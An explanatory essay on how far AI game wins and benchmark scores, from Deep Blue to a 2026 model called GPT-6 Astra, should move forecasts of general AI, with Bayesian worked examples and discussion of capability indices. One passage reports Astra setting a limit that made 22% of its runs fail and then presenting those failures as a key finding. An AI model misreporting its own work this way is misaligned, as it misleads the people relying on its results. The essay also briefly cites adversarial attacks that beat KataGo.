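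Even if the games were entirely new to Astra, they were an easy kind of new task in some respects. ARC Prize describes them as tightly bounded, with fixed goals and mechanics that always work the same way. The games are turn-based, and reaching the next level confirms that the player has understood something, which is more reliable feedback than most jobs offer.

Astra reached level 3 of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which suggests that its ability extends beyond ARC Prize's format, though people have written about that game for decades. A stricter test would change the rules of a game Astra had already learned and measure how many actions it needed to adjust. Another would give it a game with no fixed end, where it had to decide what was worth doing. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation.

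The scores also measure only average-case strength. ARC Prize's designers made the games to be new and solvable by people, but did not look for positions that Astra in particular would misjudge. KataGo also had an excellent record, but it lost to an opponent trained to find positions it misjudged.

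## How much a game result should change a forecast

The table below compares the main cases. Its last column gives a prominent claim that the developer, the press or a commentator made about each result.

| Result | Restrictions | What the system could do | Could outsiders test it? | Weakness found | Prominent claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Normal chess, but Kasparov could not study its earlier games | Chess | No | Slow build-ups in 1996, mostly fixed by 1997 | A step towards AI dominance |
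| Watson, 2011 | Clues as text only; electronic buzzer signal | Quiz questions | No, though hospitals tried other products with its name | Answers no champion would give | Medicine would be next |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Almost none | Go | No | One loss after an unlikely move | Ten years early |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | One race and one map; whole-map view in ten of eleven games | StarCraft II | Only later, in online rankings | Repeated raids on its base | No game restrictions |
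| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 17 of 117 heroes; hand-written rules for buying items | Dota 2 | For four days | Avoiding team fights and attacking buildings | Beat 99.4% of players |
| KataGo, attacked from 2022 | None | Go | Yes, without limit | Ring attacks that outlasted several repairs | Superhuman |
| GPT-6 Astra, *Montezuma's Revenge*, 2026 | Game paused while it thought | Many kinds of task | Yes | Nobody checked whether it could find every room | The last step to "weakly general AI" |
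| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Turn-based games with fixed rules | Many kinds of task | Yes, but only 25 of the 135 games are public | ARC Prize did not look for one | AGI has arrived |

Restricted game rules explain only some of the exaggeration. AlphaGo and KataGo played full Go, so checking only for banned items or a smaller board would have revealed no problem. The claims were also wrong in different ways. IBM extrapolated from a quiz show to a different job, while OpenAI Five's 99.4% figure was a share of games but was presented as a share of players. "Superhuman" accurately described KataGo's average-case strength but not its worst case.

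The weaknesses people found in game-playing systems depended heavily on how much testing they could do. In four days of public games, players found one strategy that repeatedly beat OpenAI Five, while people with unlimited access to KataGo found several attacks. AlphaGo may have fewer known weaknesses only because outsiders never had such access. Deep Blue is a partial exception because its designers had prepared for known weaknesses.

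Astra is the only system in the table that can attempt most office work, so anyone can test how broad its abilities are.

### Putting numbers on a win

Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years, and then a program wins a famous game. (The probabilities here are illustrative.) The forecaster thinks the win had a probability of 0.9 if general AI will arrive within 15 years and 0.6 if it will not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A 25% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 3, so the estimate rises to 33%.

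Someone who reads the headline as a sign that general AI is close is using a much larger likelihood ratio, perhaps without realising it. A ratio of 9 turns odds of 1 to 3 into 9 to 3, which raises the probability from 25% to 75%. To use that ratio, a reader who gives the win a 90% chance if general AI is near must give it only a 10% chance if general AI is more than 15 years away.

Two of the wins, Deep Blue's in 1997 and Watson's in 2011, are old enough to check this against. In each case, 15 years passed without machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they make 0.1 look too low.

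The two guesses also determine what the forecaster should conclude if the program loses:

| Chance of a win if general AI is near | Chance of a win if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a win | Estimate after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 33% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 33% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 75% | 4% |

The last column is a useful check. Few people would have cut their estimate from 25% to 8% if Lee Sedol had beaten AlphaGo, and 0.9 is too high a chance of an AlphaGo win for anyone who would not have done so. The second row may be closer to what they believe. In every row, the two possible estimates average 25% when weighted by how likely each outcome is. A forecaster whose estimate rises after every win must therefore be willing to lower it after a loss, or after years without a win.

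Game results change forecast dates less easily than probabilities, because general AI probably needs several different advances. Suppose it needs three, which a forecaster expects in 2030, 2040 and 2050. If a game result shows that the 2030 advance has already happened, the forecast for general AI is still 2050, unless the early success also speeds up the other two. This could explain why many researchers admired AlphaGo without changing their timelines much. AlphaGo had removed one obstacle, but they may have expected others to take longer.

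### When several wins count as one

AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go with the same algorithm. A forecaster who gave each game a ratio of 1.5 and multiplied all three would get about 3.4, which raises the estimate from 25% to 53%. This is valid only if, under each hypothesis, a win at one game would not make a win at the next more likely. For three wins W<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>2</sub> and W<sub>3</sub> and a hypothesis H, the correct probability is

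P(W<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>2</sub>, W<sub>3</sub> given H) = P(W<sub>1</sub> given H) × P(W<sub>2</sub> given W<sub>1</sub> and H) × P(W<sub>3</sub> given W<sub>1</sub>, W<sub>2</sub> and H)

Once the algorithm had worked on one board game, it was likely to work on another whether or not general AI was near. If the probability of each later win was 0.95 with general AI near and 0.90 otherwise, each has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. The three wins together have a ratio of about 1.67, which raises the estimate to 36%.

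A later win should change a forecast more when it settles a question that earlier wins left open. OpenAI Five played without search and with much of the map hidden, so its wins added more to the evidence from AlphaGo than a win at another board game would have. Deep Blue and AlphaGo are also fairly independent pieces of evidence because they used very different methods.

A win is weaker evidence when a company announces only its successes. Suppose a company tries five games, and its chance of winning each is 50% if general AI is near and 30% if it is not. If it had named one game in advance, a win in that game would have a likelihood ratio of 1.67. But if it announces whichever games it wins, the chance of at least one win is 97% if general AI is near and 83% if it is not, a ratio of only 1.16. Outsiders seldom know how many attempts came before an announcement.

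### Failed tests need the same care

A poor result on a new benchmark is often weak evidence too, because of how people choose benchmarks. ARC Prize says the ARC-AGI tests aim to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Models will score low at first on a test built around what they cannot yet do, however close general AI is. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get attention because the top models do badly on them.

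When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. Suppose such a failure had a probability of 0.85 if general AI was near and 0.95 if it was not. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.89, which lowers a 25% estimate that general AI is near to 23%. A reader who took the failure as strong evidence, with a ratio of 1/9, would have lowered the estimate from 25% to 4%. If the same reader then gave Astra's success in September a ratio of 9, the estimate would have returned to 25%.

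A model can also fail because of the test's software. Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort, but 98.0% with the other harness. Someone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model could not learn unfamiliar games.

### What a win can and cannot establish

A win is good evidence that a method works on the kind of problem the game presents. AlphaGo showed that learned judgement could replace a lot of search, and OpenAI Five showed that an existing learning algorithm could handle long games with enough practice. Both findings were useful beyond Go and Dota, and neither depended on the match being entirely fair.

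A series of results is also good evidence of the pace of progress within a domain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models struggled to beat *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, but six months later won more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty (the game has harder settings). The speed of that improvement is more informative than the latest win rate.

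Game results can also show what money and computing power can achieve. DeepMind built AlphaGo years earlier than a small team with one machine probably would have. A forecaster who knows how much a result cost can ask which other problems someone might solve by spending as much.

A short match is weak evidence of reliability. If a program wins all five of its games, its true chance of losing each one could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it loses less than 1% of the time would take about 300 straight wins. This calculation assumes the games are independent and covers only the opponents the program usually meets. KataGo could have passed such a test against professionals and still lost nearly every game to someone using the ring attack.

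Breadth of capability is the hardest thing to infer from a game result. A win by a program that can only play one game is almost no evidence of breadth, but there is a serious argument that a single score is considerable evidence of it for a general model.

### The case that one score carries general information

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings on about 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

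With a correlation of 0.73, we can learn a lot about a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another. If scores follow bell curves, a model one standard deviation above average on the first benchmark should be about 0.73 standard deviations above average on the second. It has roughly an 86% chance of scoring above average on the second.

In *Claudiness*, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models captures about half the variance. All the reported weights are positive. Balrog, a collection of games that includes the dungeon game NetHack, has a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. We should therefore expect a language model that does well at Balrog to be better at many other things.

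Epoch AI uses this common factor to produce one overall score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that model *m* scores on benchmark *b*

score = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Here C<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, D<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and α<sub>b</sub> is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of working out what pronouns refer to, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, they estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% for GPT-4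 and 93% for GPT-5.

This simple model works surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. Ho and colleagues also used the capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they would take a person. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, and a few, including the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average would.

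A forecaster who dismisses every game score from a general model as narrow therefore ignores useful information. But those last figures also suggest that the index is usually a better guide than any one benchmark. If a forecaster already knows a model's index score, one more game result adds only what the index did not predict.

### Why the common factor is not enough

The correlations between benchmarks partly reflect the passage of time. Epoch AI's data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Benchmark rankings differ more for models released within a few months of each other, which are the kind usually compared in headlines.

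We also don't know why scores on different benchmarks rise together. The *Claudiness* post describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on many apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second pattern called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models tended to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, roughly in line with the company's priorities.

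How much a game result should change a forecast depends on whether one ability governs performance on all tasks. If it does, a model that suddenly gets better at unfamiliar games should soon get better at office work too. If the abilities are separate, the developer may have improved the model's play by training it on similar games, and improving its office work would take separate effort.

Astra's results after its release showed an overall improvement, but a much smaller one than its leap on ARC-AGI-3 might suggest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an ECI score of 166, compared with 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Lee reported an overall score of 164 for Fable 5.1, while Mantell and Stewart reported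 166 on 23 October, so a two-point gap probably doesn't mean much.

The formula shows how a huge jump on one test can go with a small change in general ability. With the same harness, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that would take an increase in capability of about 3.0, almost three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With a slope of 10 it would take only 0.3. Slopes are steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a modest improvement then brings most of them within reach at once. (ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success, so the formula fits them only loosely.)

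*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this point more broadly. A small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Even the spacing of ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, much as the spacing of IQ scores does. Saying that Astra did far better than Sol on these games is therefore safer than saying it was eight times as good at learning.

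### What the labels hide

Research on benchmark validity also supports caution. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and warned that if a test of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. In October 2026 Epoch AI published reviews of individual benchmarks. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and could not judge four others for lack of information.

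Desai and colleagues found that model rankings sometimes agreed better between tests with the same format, such as multiple choice, than between tests of the same concept. By analogy, success at turn-based puzzle games might predict success at other turn-based puzzles better than it predicts success at learning a new job, even if the games and the job both involve "learning".

Their results for safety tests are a reason not to assume that everything improves together. Model rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used test of bias, agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, so a good score may mostly show that the model reasons well. They cite earlier work in which scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. But if some of those benchmarks measure capability, the rise doesn't show that more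 capable models are safer or more reliable.

### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, which gives a rare chance to compare the index with something closer to a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch AI graded the results by the standard it expects of employees, and would be happy to automate a task only if the result scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, both averaging 65%.

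Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because models may be meeting the easier requirements first. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A person would have had to notice this and redo the work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

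*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next versions in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Yet the two leaders have about the same score on the ECI, an index built from dozens of benchmarks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Since that index can miss such a large difference, the result of a single game certainly can too.

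The 17 points are limited evidence, though, because the tasks were few and came from one organisation. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested professional work with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, and ranked the two models in the opposite order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite being weak at software engineering. "Real work" is evidently as broad a label as "reasoning", so a model that is better at one company's work can still be worse at another's.

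Even very high scores on benchmarks of economically valuable work would not mean full automation. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in several of these benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. It expects success on them to mean that people delegate more work to AI, as programmers already do, without handing over whole jobs. This is still a large change, and it can happen one task at a time. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

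### Questions for the next headline

- What did the system actually do, and under what conditions? At Astra's launch, for example, OpenAI quoted the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores.
- Did the developer build or train the system for this game? If the developer won't reveal what was in the training data, the game may be less new to the system than it looks.
- What else can the same system do without further training? For a general model, look for results on unrelated tests from the same month, including tests of ordinary work.
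- How likely was this result if general AI is still decades away? If the answer is "quite likely", the estimate should hardly move, however impressive the win.
- Did earlier results already point to it? The third win by a familiar method deserves less weight than the first, and a win that a published trend predicted deserves less than one that broke the trend.
- Who chose the game, and would anyone have heard about a loss?
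- How much computing power, money and human help did it take? A high cost may limit how soon others can use the method, but it also shows what a determined company can buy.
- What would a loss have done to the forecast? Anyone who would have shrugged at a loss has little reason to change much after a win.
- Has anybody with plenty of time and full access tried to make the system fail? Until somebody has, its record shows only its average-case strength.
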